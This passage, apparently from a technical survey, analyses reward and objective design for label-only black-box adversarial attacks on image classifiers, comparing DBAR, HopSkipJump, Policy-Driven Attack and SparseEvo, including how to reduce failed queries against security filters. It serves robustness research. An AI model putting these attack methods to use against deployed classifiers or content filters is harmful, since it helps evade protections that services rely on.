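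The ratio can also favor perturbations that are larger than necessary. Suppose a policy succeeds on 40% of draws at every size $\rho$ it tries. Its mean reward is $-0.2/\rho$, which is −4 at a size of 0.05 and −2 at 0.10. The attacker therefore gains by enlarging the perturbation even though it succeeds no more often, and the ratio puts no limit on this growth.

Although no fixed λ reproduces the ratio, each success curve has its own matching value. Call the best mean reward on the curve $R^*$. Since $R^*$ is the maximum, $2p-1\le R^*\rho$ at every size, with equality only at the best one. Rearranging gives

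$$p-\frac{R^*}{2}\,\rho\ \le\ \frac12 ,$$

so the same size also maximises the weighted sum with $\lambda=R^*/2$. On the invented curve this is about 8.2.

If a second picture is twice as hard to attack, meaning that every size on its curve is doubled, the best size under the ratio doubles to 0.111, the success rate there is still 96%, and the matching λ halves to 4.1. An attacker using the weighted sum with $\lambda=10$ would perturb the first picture but leave the second unchanged, while an attacker using the ratio would perturb both without tuning anything. The units don't matter either, because measuring pixels from 0 to 255 divides every reward by 255 and leaves their order unchanged.

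An attacker who cares a great deal about size, or hardly at all, can't express this through the ratio, which fixes the trade-off implicitly. In the one-size calculation, a 1% reduction in size offsets a 1% reduction in $2p-1$, the share of successes minus the share of failures. Few attackers would choose that rule on purpose, and Huang and colleagues give no argument for it over other rules that reward successes with small perturbations.

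### Rewards near zero size

The reward has no upper or lower bound. A failure at size 0.001 receives −1,000, and a success at that size would receive 1,000. In many-image training, a group of ten draws might contain nine successes at size 0.05 and one failure at 0.005. The successes would add 180 in total and the failure −200, so the mean reward would be negative even though 90% of the draws succeeded.

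Subtracting the critic's estimate helps if the critic can predict the outcome. If it correctly predicts about −200 on that picture, the failure has an advantage near zero and barely affects the update. But when the label is uncertain, the rewards for success and failure differ by $2/\rho$, which is 400 at a size of 0.005 and 40 at 0.05. The smallest perturbations near a decision boundary then influence the networks most.

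The problem is worse with very few input values. In the one-pixel picture, every draw close enough to zero fails. For a normal policy, draws between 0.001 and 0.01 contribute about as much to the average loss as those between 0.0001 and 0.001, and the same holds for every smaller tenfold range. The mean reward is therefore minus infinity for every normal policy, however well it attacks. With two values, the mean is finite but the variance is still infinite. With three or more, both are finite.

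A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a perturbation of nearly zero size is extremely unlikely unless the policy has become very narrow. If the means are zero and all the standard deviations are equal, the L∞ size typically varies by less than a tenth from draw to draw. Extreme rewards are therefore mainly a risk when the policy uses very different sizes for different pictures.

The scale of the reward also changes during training on a single image, though more slowly. DBAR starts with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest of 3,072 changes is then about 1.9, so the reward is about $\pm0.5$. When the perturbation size has fallen to 0.04, the reward is $\pm25$, nearly fifty times as large. The critic has to adjust to this change, and the pseudocode doesn't rescale the advantages.

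Adding a small constant to the denominator would bound the reward. With $(2s-1)/(\rho+0.02)$, no reward could exceed 50. The constant would also weaken the penalty on size, since success probability would only need to rise with size at a rate of $(2p-1)/(2\rho+0.04)$ to keep the expected reward unchanged. On the invented curve, the best size would rise from 0.0555 to 0.057, with 97% success. But the attacker would again have to choose a constant, and its effect would depend on the units of size.

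Sarkar and colleagues' reward has a related weakness. If a step removes almost as much noise as it adds, the change in L2 size is close to zero and the ratio can be enormous. If the size falls while the probability measure improves, the ratio is negative, even though both changes help the attacker. Their agent makes such cases less likely by adding noise to more patches than it cleans at each step. It also cleans the image again after the label changes, so it doesn't rely on the reward alone to keep the perturbation small.

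### Training on many images

Huang and colleagues tested the many-image version against ResNet20 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. After 60 iterations, perturbations sampled from the policy succeeded about 50% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 60% on CIFAR-100. The perturbations were larger at the beginning, which they attributed to different images pushing the shared networks toward conflicting changes.

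As training continued, the success rate fell slightly while the reward improved. Huang and colleagues explain that the policy was earning more by making its perturbations smaller. Invented numbers show how this can happen. If 60% of perturbations succeed at a size of 0.06, the mean reward is

$$\frac{2\times0.60-1}{0.06}=3.33 .$$

If the size then falls to 0.045 and the success rate to 58%, the mean reward is

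$$\frac{2\times0.58-1}{0.045}=3.56 .$$

The attacker's success rate has fallen by two percentage points, but its ratio of success to size has risen by 7%. At the smaller size, the ratio is higher than before as long as the success rate stays above 57.5%. A policy with a 95% success rate could lose more percentage points, since the same cut in size would raise its ratio as long as success stayed above about 84%.

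Whether the decline is a fault depends on what the attacker wants. In the invented example, the weighted sum also improves for any λ above 1.33, because $0.02/0.015=1.33$. An attacker using the stated objective with $\lambda=5$ would therefore prefer the trade. Huang and colleagues call this a problem, so they seem to want success weighted more heavily than it is in their reward, but they never give a value of λ for judging the trade.

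The explanation fits CIFAR-100 better than CIFAR-10. In the one-size calculation, shrinking perturbations gains nothing when the success rate is exactly 50%. But an average of 50% can hide large differences between pictures. Suppose attacks succeed 90% of the time on half of the pictures and 10% of the time on the other half, all at a size of 0.04. The mean rewards for the two halves are 20 and −20. If the policy shrinks the perturbations for the easy half to 0.03 and their success rate drops to 85%, the mean reward for that half rises to 23.3. Overall success falls from 50% to 47.5%, the average size falls to 0.035, and the overall mean reward rises from 0 to 1.7. This would produce the reported pattern, but Huang and colleagues don't break the results down by picture, and a decline that they describe as slight could also be training noise.

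The DBAR paper also doesn't report a separate test on pictures that the networks never saw in training, though its claim of a query-free attack after training matters most for such pictures. Domico and colleagues compared training pictures with new ones for their score-based agents. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 classifier, RL Min Norm succeeded on 58% of the training pictures and 62% of the new ones, with average L2 perturbation sizes of 0.32 and 0.35. A trained attack policy can therefore work on new pictures, at least when it can still query the model and see scores during the attack. DBAR's many-image policy would have to work without queries or scores.

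Perturbation sizes also varied widely in RL Min Norm despite its size penalty, so DBAR isn't the only method that has difficulty controlling size through a reward. Domico and colleagues conclude that their agent has difficulty reducing size and queries at the same time when only the reward guides it.

### Giving success more weight

Huang and colleagues suggest that giving successful attacks more weight in the reward would mitigate the decline, but they don't give a formula or test the idea. The most direct reading is to multiply the reward for success by a constant, which makes the problem worse in the one-size model. For instance, changing the numerator from $2s-1$ to $4s-1$ raises the reward for a success to $3/\rho$ and leaves the reward for a failure at $-1/\rho$.

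The derivation below is not from Huang and colleagues, and it again assumes that all of a policy's perturbations have the same size. Let a success earn $A/\rho$ and a failure $-B/\rho$. The mean reward is

$$\frac{Ap-B(1-p)}{\rho}=(A+B)\,\frac{p-q}{\rho},\qquad q=\frac{B}{A+B}.$$

The factor $A+B$ is the same at every size, so it doesn't affect which size is best. Only $q$ matters, and it is the success rate at which the attacker breaks even. Setting the derivative to zero gives

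$$p'=\frac{p-q}{\rho}.$$

$q$ is one half in the original reward. Tripling the success branch lowers $q$ to one quarter, which increases the penalty for size, so the best perturbation is smaller and succeeds less often. Tripling the failure branch raises $q$ to three quarters and has the opposite effect.

This happens because the objective rewards smaller perturbations when the attack succeeds. Cutting a successful perturbation from 0.06 to 0.05 gains the attacker 3.3 at the original success weight and 10 when that weight is tripled. The risk of failure is the reason to keep perturbations large, and the weight on failures hasn't changed.

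An attacker could instead pay a separate bonus $b$ for each success, regardless of size. The mean reward becomes $(2p-1)/\rho+bp$, and the condition for the best size becomes

$$p'=\frac{2p-1}{\rho\,(2+b\rho)} .$$

A positive bonus makes the right-hand side smaller, so size is cheaper and the best success rate is higher. Shrinking the perturbation doesn't increase the bonus, which is why it works where the multiplier fails. The invented curve gives these results:

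| Reward for success | Reward for failure | Best size | Success rate there |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\rho$ | $-1/\rho$ | 0.0555 | 96% |
| $3/\rho$ | $-1/\rho$ | 0.053 | 93% |
| $1/\rho$ | $-3/\rho$ | 0.0595 | 98% |
| $1/\rho+20$ | $-1/\rho$ | 0.058 | 97% |

The success rate on this curve never falls below about 90%, however large the multiplier on success. It reaches that limit as $q$ approaches zero and the attacker maximises $p/\rho$. The best perturbation grows without limit as the multiplier on failure increases.

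The direction of these effects doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. Raising $q$ by $\Delta$ lowers the score $(p-q)/\rho$ by $\Delta/\rho$, which is a bigger loss for smaller perturbations, so a larger size that already scored higher than a smaller one still does. Lowering $q$ favours the smaller size in the same way. The bonus adds $bp$, which favours whichever size succeeds more often.

The example of declining success gives the same answer without any calculus:

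| Reward | 60% success at 0.06 | 58% success at 0.045 | Better for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.33 | 3.56 | the smaller size |
| Success tripled | 23.3 | 29.3 | the smaller size |
| Failure tripled | −10.0 | −15.1 | the larger size |
| Bonus of 20 | 15.3 | 15.2 | the larger size |

When the success branch is tripled, the gain from shrinking rises from 7% to 26%. Tripling the failure branch removes the gain, as does any bonus above about 11.

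A fixed reward for success also has some experimental support in the label-only setting, though with a different measure of size. Bakos and colleagues trained a PPO agent to change pixels one at a time in pictures of traffic signs. The agent receives −1 for each pixel changed, $+10$ if the label becomes wrong, and −10 if the label is still correct after 32 changes. A success totals 1 after 9 changes and −22 after 32, while a failure totals −42. Each extra pixel lowers the total by the same amount, whether it is the second or the thirtieth.

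Over all of training, the agents succeeded in about 74% of episodes against ResNet18, 73% against MobileNetV2 and 83% against DenseNet121. Agents that saw only labels learned more slowly at first than those that also saw confidences, but ended with similar success rates. Bakos and colleagues did not compare this reward with one that divides success by size, so the result shows only that an attacker can learn from labels without that division.

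The one-size model also leaves out how quickly the attacker learns, which can depend on the form of the reward. Krone and colleagues tested this in their score-based attack, which trains a new policy for each picture and stops at the first success. Their reward was the log-probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class. Using plain probabilities instead leaves the reward positive for exactly the same perturbations, but the average number of queries rose from 107 to 579. Tripling one branch of DBAR's reward, or adding a bonus, could likewise change the number of queries as well as the best size, and only an experiment could measure that.

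## What a failed attempt tells the attacker

The objectives described so far give single attempts these values:

| Objective | Success | Failure | Which of two failures ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict condition (a loss, so lower is better) | $\rho$ | $+\infty$ | neither |
| Success indicator alone | 1 | 0 | neither |
| Success minus weighted size | $1-\lambda\rho$ | $-\lambda\rho$ | the smaller one |
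| Fixed budget | 0 | −1 | neither |
| Ratio reward | $1/\rho$ | $-1/\rho$ | the larger one |

The boundary distance has no row because it scores directions, not attempts.

The weighted sum and the ratio rank failures in opposite orders, but both rank them by size alone, regardless of direction. Suppose two perturbations of L∞ size 0.04 both fail. One points almost straight at the nearest wrong label and would succeed if scaled up to 0.041, while the other would fail at any size. The ratio gives both a score of −25. The attacker knows each size before sending the query, so ranking the two failures adds no information from the model beyond the fact that both failed.

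### The flat region around the original

If the smallest successful perturbation has size $\rho^*$, every perturbation smaller than that fails, whatever its direction. For random perturbations, the region of near-certain failure extends far beyond $\rho^*$. Suppose the boundary is a flat surface at L2 distance $\rho^*$ from a picture of $n$ values, and the attacker adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each value. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the surface brings the picture closer to it, and that part also has standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance of success is therefore

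$$P(s=1)=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho^*}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The total length of the noise is about $\sigma\sqrt n$. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values, noise that succeeds 1% of the time is about 24 times as long as the smallest successful perturbation. Noise ten times as long succeeds less than once in 50 million tries.

This calculation suggests why the starting standard deviation matters so much in DBAR. If $\rho^*$ is 0.2, a policy centred on the original picture succeeds 34% of the time with DBAR's default standard deviation of 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it succeeds about once in 32,000 tries, and the image experiments allowed only 20,000 queries.

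Huang and colleagues found that DBAR has difficulty finding a first success when its starting standard deviation is too small. They think this probably explains its weak result on STL10, a set of larger photographs, where it succeeded on 78% of pictures against a VGG11 network, compared with 90% for HopSkipJump. They don't report a rerun with a larger starting value, so the explanation remains a guess. For time series, whose values weren't scaled to between 0 and 1, they set the starting standard deviation to 80 to avoid the same difficulty.

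When every draw fails, the ratio reward still tends to widen the policy. But if the policy is centred on the original picture, each draw $\delta$ is as likely as its opposite $-\delta$ and gets the same reward, so the average update to the centre is zero and the attacker doesn't learn which way to move it. The widening is also weak in a picture of 3,072 values, because the draws have similar L∞ sizes and so get nearly equal rewards.

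### The information in one label

Information theory gives a limit on how much an attacker can learn from one yes-or-no answer. If the attacker expects success with probability $p$, the answer carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\ \text{bits.}$$

| Expected chance of success | Information per query | From a success | From a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
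| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits | 0.014 bits |

When a query has a 1% chance of success, the attacker learns almost nothing from a failure because they expected it. They need about twelve such queries to learn as much, on average, as they would from one query with a 50% chance of success, where a failure is as informative as a success.

Binary search gains one bit per query, the most that a success-or-failure result can give, if the boundary is equally likely to lie in either half of the bracket. To learn about direction at a similar rate, the attacker has to send queries from a point where about half of them fail.

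### Probing at the boundary

HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, sends most of its queries from such a place. They blame part of the Boundary Attack's inefficiency on its habit of discarding failed perturbations. Their attack starts from a picture with a wrong label and repeats three steps:

1. The attacker runs a binary search between the current picture and the original, stopping just on the successful side of the boundary.
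2. From there, the attacker sends $B$ probes in random directions and uses the labels to estimate which direction leads most steeply into the region of wrong labels.
3. The attacker moves in that direction. The first step tried in round $t$ is the current distance from the original divided by $\sqrt t$, and the attacker halves it until the label is wrong.

The number of probes starts at 100 and grows with $\sqrt t$. Write $u_b$ for the random direction of probe $b$, a vector of length one, and let $\phi_b$ be $+1$ if the probe succeeds and $-1$ if it fails. The basic estimate is

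$$v=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi_b\,u_b .$$

A failed probe in one direction adds to the estimate exactly what a successful probe in the opposite direction would add. On a flat boundary, about half of the probes fail, and the failures contribute as much as the successes. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a point exactly on a smooth boundary, the average of $v$ approaches the true gradient direction as the probes get shorter.

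The binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, however. It always stops slightly on the successful side, so more than half of the probes succeed. The attack corrects for this by subtracting a baseline, the mean $\bar\phi$ of the $B$ results:

$$\hat v=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\phi_b-\bar\phi)\,u_b .$$

The attack's own settings can produce an uneven split between successful and failed probes. For L2, the search tolerance is $n^{-3/2}$ times the distance from the original, and each probe is $1/n$ times that distance long. A random probe typically moves $1/\sqrt n$ of its length perpendicular to the boundary, a distance equal to the search tolerance. If the picture lies a full tolerance on the adversarial side of a flat boundary, about 84 of 100 probes succeed and 16 fail.

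If 84 of 100 probes succeed, and successes score +1 and failures −1, the mean score is $0.84-0.16=0.68$. Subtracting it gives each success a weight of 0.32 and each failure a weight of −1.68. This puts more weight on the rare failures, which show where the boundary is. Without the subtraction, the 84 successes would add up to a mostly random vector, since nearly any direction succeeds. For an image with 3,072 values, subtracting the mean raises the expected cosine between the estimate and the true direction from 0.087 to 0.119. Without it, the attacker would need 87% more probes to get the same improvement.

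If all probes succeed, every weight is zero and the batch gives no direction. This can happen when the probes are too short to cross the boundary. If the probes are too long, the curvature of the boundary distorts the estimate. Chen and colleagues tested five probe lengths on a CIFAR-10 network, from a hundredth to a hundred times their chosen value. Their chosen length gave estimates with the highest average cosine similarity to the network's real gradient. Subtracting the mean also improved the estimates, especially at badly chosen lengths, where the split between successes and failures was most uneven.

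The attack as a whole was much faster than the Boundary Attack in their untargeted tests:

| Median L2 size after | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

Other groups measured smaller advantages. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that HopSkipJump needed 1,752 queries to reach a median L2 perturbation of 10 on ImageNet, while the Boundary Attack needed 4,555. In Shukla and colleagues' tests, the two attacks performed almost equally well after 1,000 queries. Different starting images and settings may explain part of the disagreement. HopSkipJump also replaces the Boundary Attack's small random moves with long steps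 and binary searches, so none of these comparisons isolates the value of the failed queries.

The figure of one bit per query also depends on the model always giving the same picture the same label. If random noise reversed the success signal 10% of the time, a query at the boundary would yield at most 0.53 bits. Chen and colleagues found that HopSkipJump became unstable against a defence that takes a majority vote over random points near the input. The binary search had trouble locating the boundary, so they had to loosen its tolerance to 0.01. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the attack to classifiers whose answers vary at random.

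### Averaging labels over noisy copies

Failures can also help an attacker measure how secure a success is. The substitute score of Ilyas and colleagues does this. With $m$ noisy copies of a picture and $\xi_j$ for the noise in copy $j$, it is

$$\hat S(\delta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}s(\delta+\xi_j).$$

The attack tests 50 copies of each picture, with noise of up to 0.001 added to each pixel value. The substitute score is the share of copies that get the desired label, so a picture with 20 failed copies scores 0.6 and one with 15 scores 0.7. Both pictures may get the desired label without noise, but the failures suggest that the second is farther inside the desired region. With 50 copies, the standard error near these scores is about 0.07, so a gap of 0.1 could still be due to chance.

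Near the original image, all 50 copies would fail, so the score would be zero in every direction. The attack therefore starts from an image that already has the desired label, then moves towards the original while keeping that label.

The score changes only very close to the boundary. For a flat boundary that depends on many pixels, noise of this size typically moves a copy about 0.0006 towards or away from the boundary in L2. At three times that distance from the boundary, nearly all copies get the same label, so the score barely changes. More noise would widen the region where the score changes, but the score would average over a larger and possibly more curved part of the boundary.

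Each gradient estimate uses 50 points with 50 noisy copies each, or 2,500 queries, so the median of 2.7 million queries in the label-only test covers about 1,080 estimates. This uses queries inefficiently, because the attacker measures a few directions precisely instead of many roughly. With 268,203 pixel values, 50 random directions give an average cosine of at most about 0.014 with the true gradient, even if every score is exact. If the attacker instead sent 2,500 single probes from a flat boundary, as in HopSkipJump, the expected cosine would be about 0.077.

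Some services return a ranked list of labels without scores, and Ilyas and colleagues designed their method to use these lists too. If the list has $k$ labels, the method gives each copy a value of $k$ minus the rank of the desired label. With five labels, a copy for which the desired label ranks second gets 3, and one for which it ranks fourth gets 1. Neither copy has succeeded, but the attacker can tell which is closer. An attacker who sees only the top label can't tell this from one query.

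### Rewards of zero, one and two

*Policy-Driven Attack* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gets a graded result from plain labels by choosing where to test each direction. A neural network takes the current picture, which lies near the boundary, and outputs a search direction. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, runs a binary search back towards the original, and records $\ell$, how much closer the new boundary point is to the original. The current L2 distance from the original is $r$.

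The attacker then draws 25 random directions around the proposed one. For each, the attacker takes the same small step and moves the result towards the original until its distance is $r$. If the label there is correct, the reward is 0. Otherwise, the attacker tests again at $r-0.25\,\ell$, and the reward is 2 if that query also succeeds and 1 if it fails.

Suppose $r=5$ and the proposed direction saves 0.04. The attacker tests each new direction at distances of 5 and 4.99. A direction scores 0 if it fails at 5, and 1 if it succeeds at 5 but fails at 4.99. The failure at 4.99 is useful because the attacker already knows the direction worked at 5. Each direction takes at most two queries, far fewer than a binary search would need.

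The attack trains its network on these rewards with REINFORCE, which weights each draw in the update by its reward. A direction with reward 0 therefore doesn't push the policy away, unlike a failure in HopSkipJump, which counts as −1. If all 25 rewards are zero, the network learns nothing about directions from the batch, and the attacker doubles the spread of the next draws. The attack uses only the direction of each draw, so a wider spread makes the directions more varied without making the perturbations larger. In DBAR, the spread also determines the perturbation size.

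The thresholds affect how often a batch is informative. Yan and colleagues tried several pairs on the MNIST digits, and the pairs performed similarly at first. After 25,000 queries, the mean perturbation size was 1.64 with thresholds of $0$ and $\ell/4$, but 1.86 with thresholds of $\ell/2$ and $\ell$. A likely reason is that fewer directions pass the harder tests late in a search, so more rewards are zero.

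In the main untargeted tests, the attack had a large early lead over HopSkipJump that mostly disappeared later:

| Mean L2 size after | 100 queries | 1,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 36.6 | 14.3 | 4.85 | 1.48 |
| ImageNet, Policy-Driven Attack | 12.0 | 6.75 | 4.09 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 3.04 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, Policy-Driven Attack | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
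| CIFAR-10 with a hardened network, HopSkipJump | 7.98 | 4.35 | 2.52 | 1.79 |
| CIFAR-10 with a hardened network, Policy-Driven Attack | 2.64 | 2.37 | 1.93 | 1.57 |

The lead lasted against the hardened network, which had been trained on adversarial examples. Yan and colleagues suggest that such networks have smoother boundaries, which the policy network can learn more easily.

These query counts exclude pre-training. Before the test, the policy network learned from attacks on 5,000 other pictures for CIFAR-10 and 50,000 for ImageNet, all against the same target model. Yan and colleagues justify this by assuming that the attacker has many pictures to alter and can spread the pre-training queries over them.

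Pre-training accounts for the early lead. On MNIST, HopSkipJump's mean perturbation size after 100 queries was 7.27. The Policy-Driven Attack's was 2.20 with full pre-training, 3.03 with only 50 pre-training images, and 9.05 with an untrained network. A simpler version, which learned one direction for each image and used no network, reached 7.31 after 100 queries and 1.65 after 25,000, compared with 1.64 for HopSkipJump after 25,000. So the graded rewards seem about as useful as HopSkipJump's values of +1 and −1, and the network does better when it has learned from earlier attacks.

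An attacker could avoid the uncounted queries by pre-training against a different model, but would lose part of the benefit. On one CIFAR-10 network, policies pre-trained on two other networks reached 1.41 and 2.72 after 100 queries, compared with 4.57 for HopSkipJump. After 1,000 queries, they reached 0.90 and 1.32, compared with 0.91 for HopSkipJump.

### When failures have their own cost

All of these methods treat a failed query as no more expensive than a successful one. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for security filters. If the attacker wants a filter to accept unwanted content, a failed query is one in which the filter recognises that content, and the service may respond by restricting or closing the account. They therefore measure the cost of an attack as

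$$c_0\,Q_{\text{total}}+c_{\text{fail}}\,Q_{\text{fail}},$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ counts all queries, $Q_{\text{fail}}$ counts the failed ones, $c_0$ is the basic price of a query and $c_{\text{fail}}$ is the extra price of a failure. In their ImageNet tests of five existing attacks, between 50% and 84% of queries failed.

They compare attacks by how many failed queries it takes to reach a given perturbation size. An attacker could also add the cost of failures to the weighted sum, which would give it a third term:

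$$P(s=1)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\rho]-\kappa\,\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{fail}}].$$

This combined form is not theirs. The constant $\kappa$ is the success probability that the attacker would give up to avoid one failed query. With the new term, the value of a single attempt is $s-\lambda\rho-\kappa(1-s)$, which ranks attempts exactly as the old objective would with $\lambda/(1+\kappa)$ in place of $\lambda$. Over a whole search, though, the term can change where the attacker should send queries.

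At the boundary, half of the queries fail, so the attacker learns one bit per query and two bits per failure. If 90% of queries succeed, the attacker learns only 0.47 bits per query but 4.7 bits per failure. The boundary is therefore the best place to probe if all queries count equally, but not necessarily if failures are much worse for the attacker than successes. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks on this principle and reduced failed queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, in some cases by sending far more queries in total.

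Suppose one search uses 1,000 queries, of which 500 fail, and another reaches the same perturbation size with 3,000 queries, of which 100 fail. The longer search has a lower total penalty only if the extra penalty for a failure is more than five times the basic penalty for every query. Debenedetti and colleagues note that the true penalties are hard to estimate and vary between applications.

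## How the choice of norm changes the trade-off

The objectives compare successful perturbations by size, and size depends on the norm. An attacker who keeps the formula but switches the norm therefore has a different problem to solve. Suppose the attacker adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to all $n$ values of a picture. The noise typically has these sizes:

| Norm | Typical size | CIFAR-10 picture (3,072 values) | ImageNet picture (150,528 values) |
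|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | largest of $n$ absolute changes | 3.7σ | 4.6σ |
| L2 | $\sigma\sqrt n$ | 55σ | 388σ |
| L1 | $n\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$ | 2,450σ | 120,000σ |

Noise with $\sigma=0.01$ on a CIFAR-10 picture has an L∞ size of 0.037, so its penalty in the weighted sum with $\lambda=10$ is 0.37. The same noise has an L2 size of 0.55, which raises the penalty to 5.5, and in L1 the penalty is 245. A success is worth only 1, so under L2 or L1 the attacker would do better to leave the picture unchanged.

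No single rescaling of λ makes the L2 and L∞ penalties agree for every perturbation. A λ of 0.67 in L2 would bring the penalty for this noise back to 0.37. But if the attacker changes a single value by 0.5, the size is 0.5 in both norms, and the penalty is 5 in L∞ and 0.33 in L2. Matching $\lambda=10$ in L∞ therefore requires dividing λ by 15 for the noise but leaving it at 10 for the single change. An L2 setting also doesn't carry over to larger images, because noise of the same strength has seven times the L2 norm on ImageNet.

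The ratio reward has no λ. Changing the norm multiplies the rewards of perturbations that differ only in scale by the same factor, which preserves their ranking, but it can reverse the ranking of perturbations with different shapes.

### Converting a limit

For limits, the general relation between L∞ and L2 is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\ \le\ \|\delta\|_2\ \le\ \sqrt n\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

A perturbation's L2 size equals its L∞ size when only one value changes, and reaches its maximum of $\sqrt{d}$ times the L∞ size when all $d$ values change by the same amount. Krone and colleagues use an L∞ limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10, which they describe as typical. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3072 values, so this limit allows an L2 size of up to $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255\approx1.74$.

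The conversion works in only one direction. An L2 limit of 1.74 would allow the attacker to turn one black pixel white. This change has an L2 size of $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ but an L∞ size of 1, about 32 times the original L∞ limit.

A looser limit doesn't guarantee more successes when queries are scarce. In a 224 by 224 colour image, a perturbation within an L∞ limit of 0.05 has an L2 norm of at most 19.4. The L2 limit of 20 in the tests by Shukla and colleagues therefore allows every perturbation that their L∞ limit does, and many others. Yet their attack's success rate was about 67% under either limit. The attack searched a different space for each norm, which probably mattered more than the size of the permitted region.

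### Which changes each norm favours

The four-pixel perturbation from the start, $(0.03,\,0,\,-0.04,\,0)$, shows what an attacker gains by trimming it:

| Change to the perturbation | L∞ falls by | L2 falls by | L1 falls by | L0 falls by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the 0.04 change by 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Reduce the 0.03 change by 0.001 | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Remove the 0.03 change entirely | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 |

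The L∞ norm depends only on the largest change to any pixel value, so shrinking a smaller change doesn't reduce it. If several values tie for the largest change, the attacker has to shrink all of them. Shrinking any change reduces the L2 norm, and the same reduction helps more when it's made to a larger change. For L1, a given reduction lowers the norm equally wherever it's made, while L0 falls only when a pixel returns to its original value.

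The choice of norm matters for an attack such as DBAR, which learns from the sizes of random draws. An L2 size depends on every value in the draw, while an L∞ size depends only on the largest absolute value. If all 3,072 values have the same spread, each would set the L∞ size in about one draw in 3,072, or six or seven times over the 20,000 queries allowed in DBAR's image experiments.

The shape of the best perturbation also depends on the norm. Suppose the label flips once

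$$4\delta_1+2\delta_2+\delta_3+\delta_4\ \ge\ 0.8 .$$

The weights sum to 8, so the weighted sum of the pixel changes can't exceed 8 times the largest change. For the weighted sum to reach 0.8, the L∞ size must be at least $0.8/8=0.1$, and the attacker reaches that minimum by changing every pixel by 0.1. In L2, the attacker should change each pixel in proportion to its weight. In L1 and L0, the attacker should put the whole change into the pixel with the largest weight.

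| Perturbation | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.1)$ | **0.1** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 |
| $(0.145,\ 0.073,\ 0.036,\ 0.036)$ | 0.145 | **0.171** | 0.291 | 4 |
| $(0.2,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.2** | **1** |

All three perturbations reach the boundary, and each is the smallest in the norm it was built for. If some weights were negative, the corresponding entries of the L∞ solution would be negative too, which is why directions whose entries are all +1 or −1, like those in RayS, suit that norm. HopSkipJump similarly steps along its estimated direction for L2 but keeps only the signs for L∞.

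Defences don't transfer fully between norms. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports that training a network on L2 perturbations only partly reduces the success of attacks that minimise the number of changed pixels.

### Counting pixels

Under the L0 norm, perturbation size is the number of changed pixels, so a search can't shrink it gradually. A Gaussian policy like DBAR's would make no progress, because every draw changes every value and the count never falls. Instead, the attacker has to choose which pixels to change. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and about 9.3 trillion possible sets of five, before any choice of colours. *Sparse-RS* (2020), which describes a score-based attack, argues that random search is particularly suitable for combinatorial constraints of this kind.

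The steps have one advantage. The smallest possible change is one pixel, so a ratio reward measured in L0 would never exceed 1, and the enormous rewards near zero size would disappear. (The unchanged picture would still need a rule of its own.)

Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022), in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, introduced SparseEvo, an evolutionary attack that needs only labels. It avoids the choice of colours by borrowing them from a second picture:

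1. The attacker takes a starting picture that already has a suitable label. For a targeted attack this is a picture of the target class. For an untargeted one, the attacker adds salt-and-pepper noise to the original until the label is wrong.
2. A candidate is a list with one bit per pixel. A 1 takes the pixel from the starting picture and a 0 keeps the original. The attacker creates ten successful candidates by switching off a random 0.4% of the bits in each.
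3. In each round, the attacker mixes two candidates at random and switches off any bit of the best candidate that is off in the mixture. The attacker then switches off a small random share of the remaining bits (0.1% for targeted attacks on ImageNet).
4. The attacker queries the result, and it replaces the worst of the ten candidates if its loss is lower.

The loss is the strict condition again, with $\rho$ measured in L2 even though the aim is a small L0 size. The two measures can rank perturbations differently. Ten pixels that each change by 0.1 have an L2 size of 0.32, while one pixel that changes by 0.5 has an L2 size of 0.5, so the loss favours the ten-pixel change. Vo and colleagues say they found L2 a better stand-in than L1, but they give no figures.

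The choice of norm can hardly matter in the pseudocode. Step 3 only switches bits off, so each new success changes a subset of the pixels that the current best candidate changes, and is smaller in L0, L1 and L2. By the tenth success, the ten candidates are nested, so they rank in the same order under all three norms. The mixing step then has no effect, because the other nine candidates include every pixel that the best one changes. After that, the attack restores a small random share of the remaining changed pixels and keeps the result if it succeeds. This is a simpler search than the word "evolutionary" suggests, though the released code may differ.

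That search works well. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, the median share of changed pixels was:

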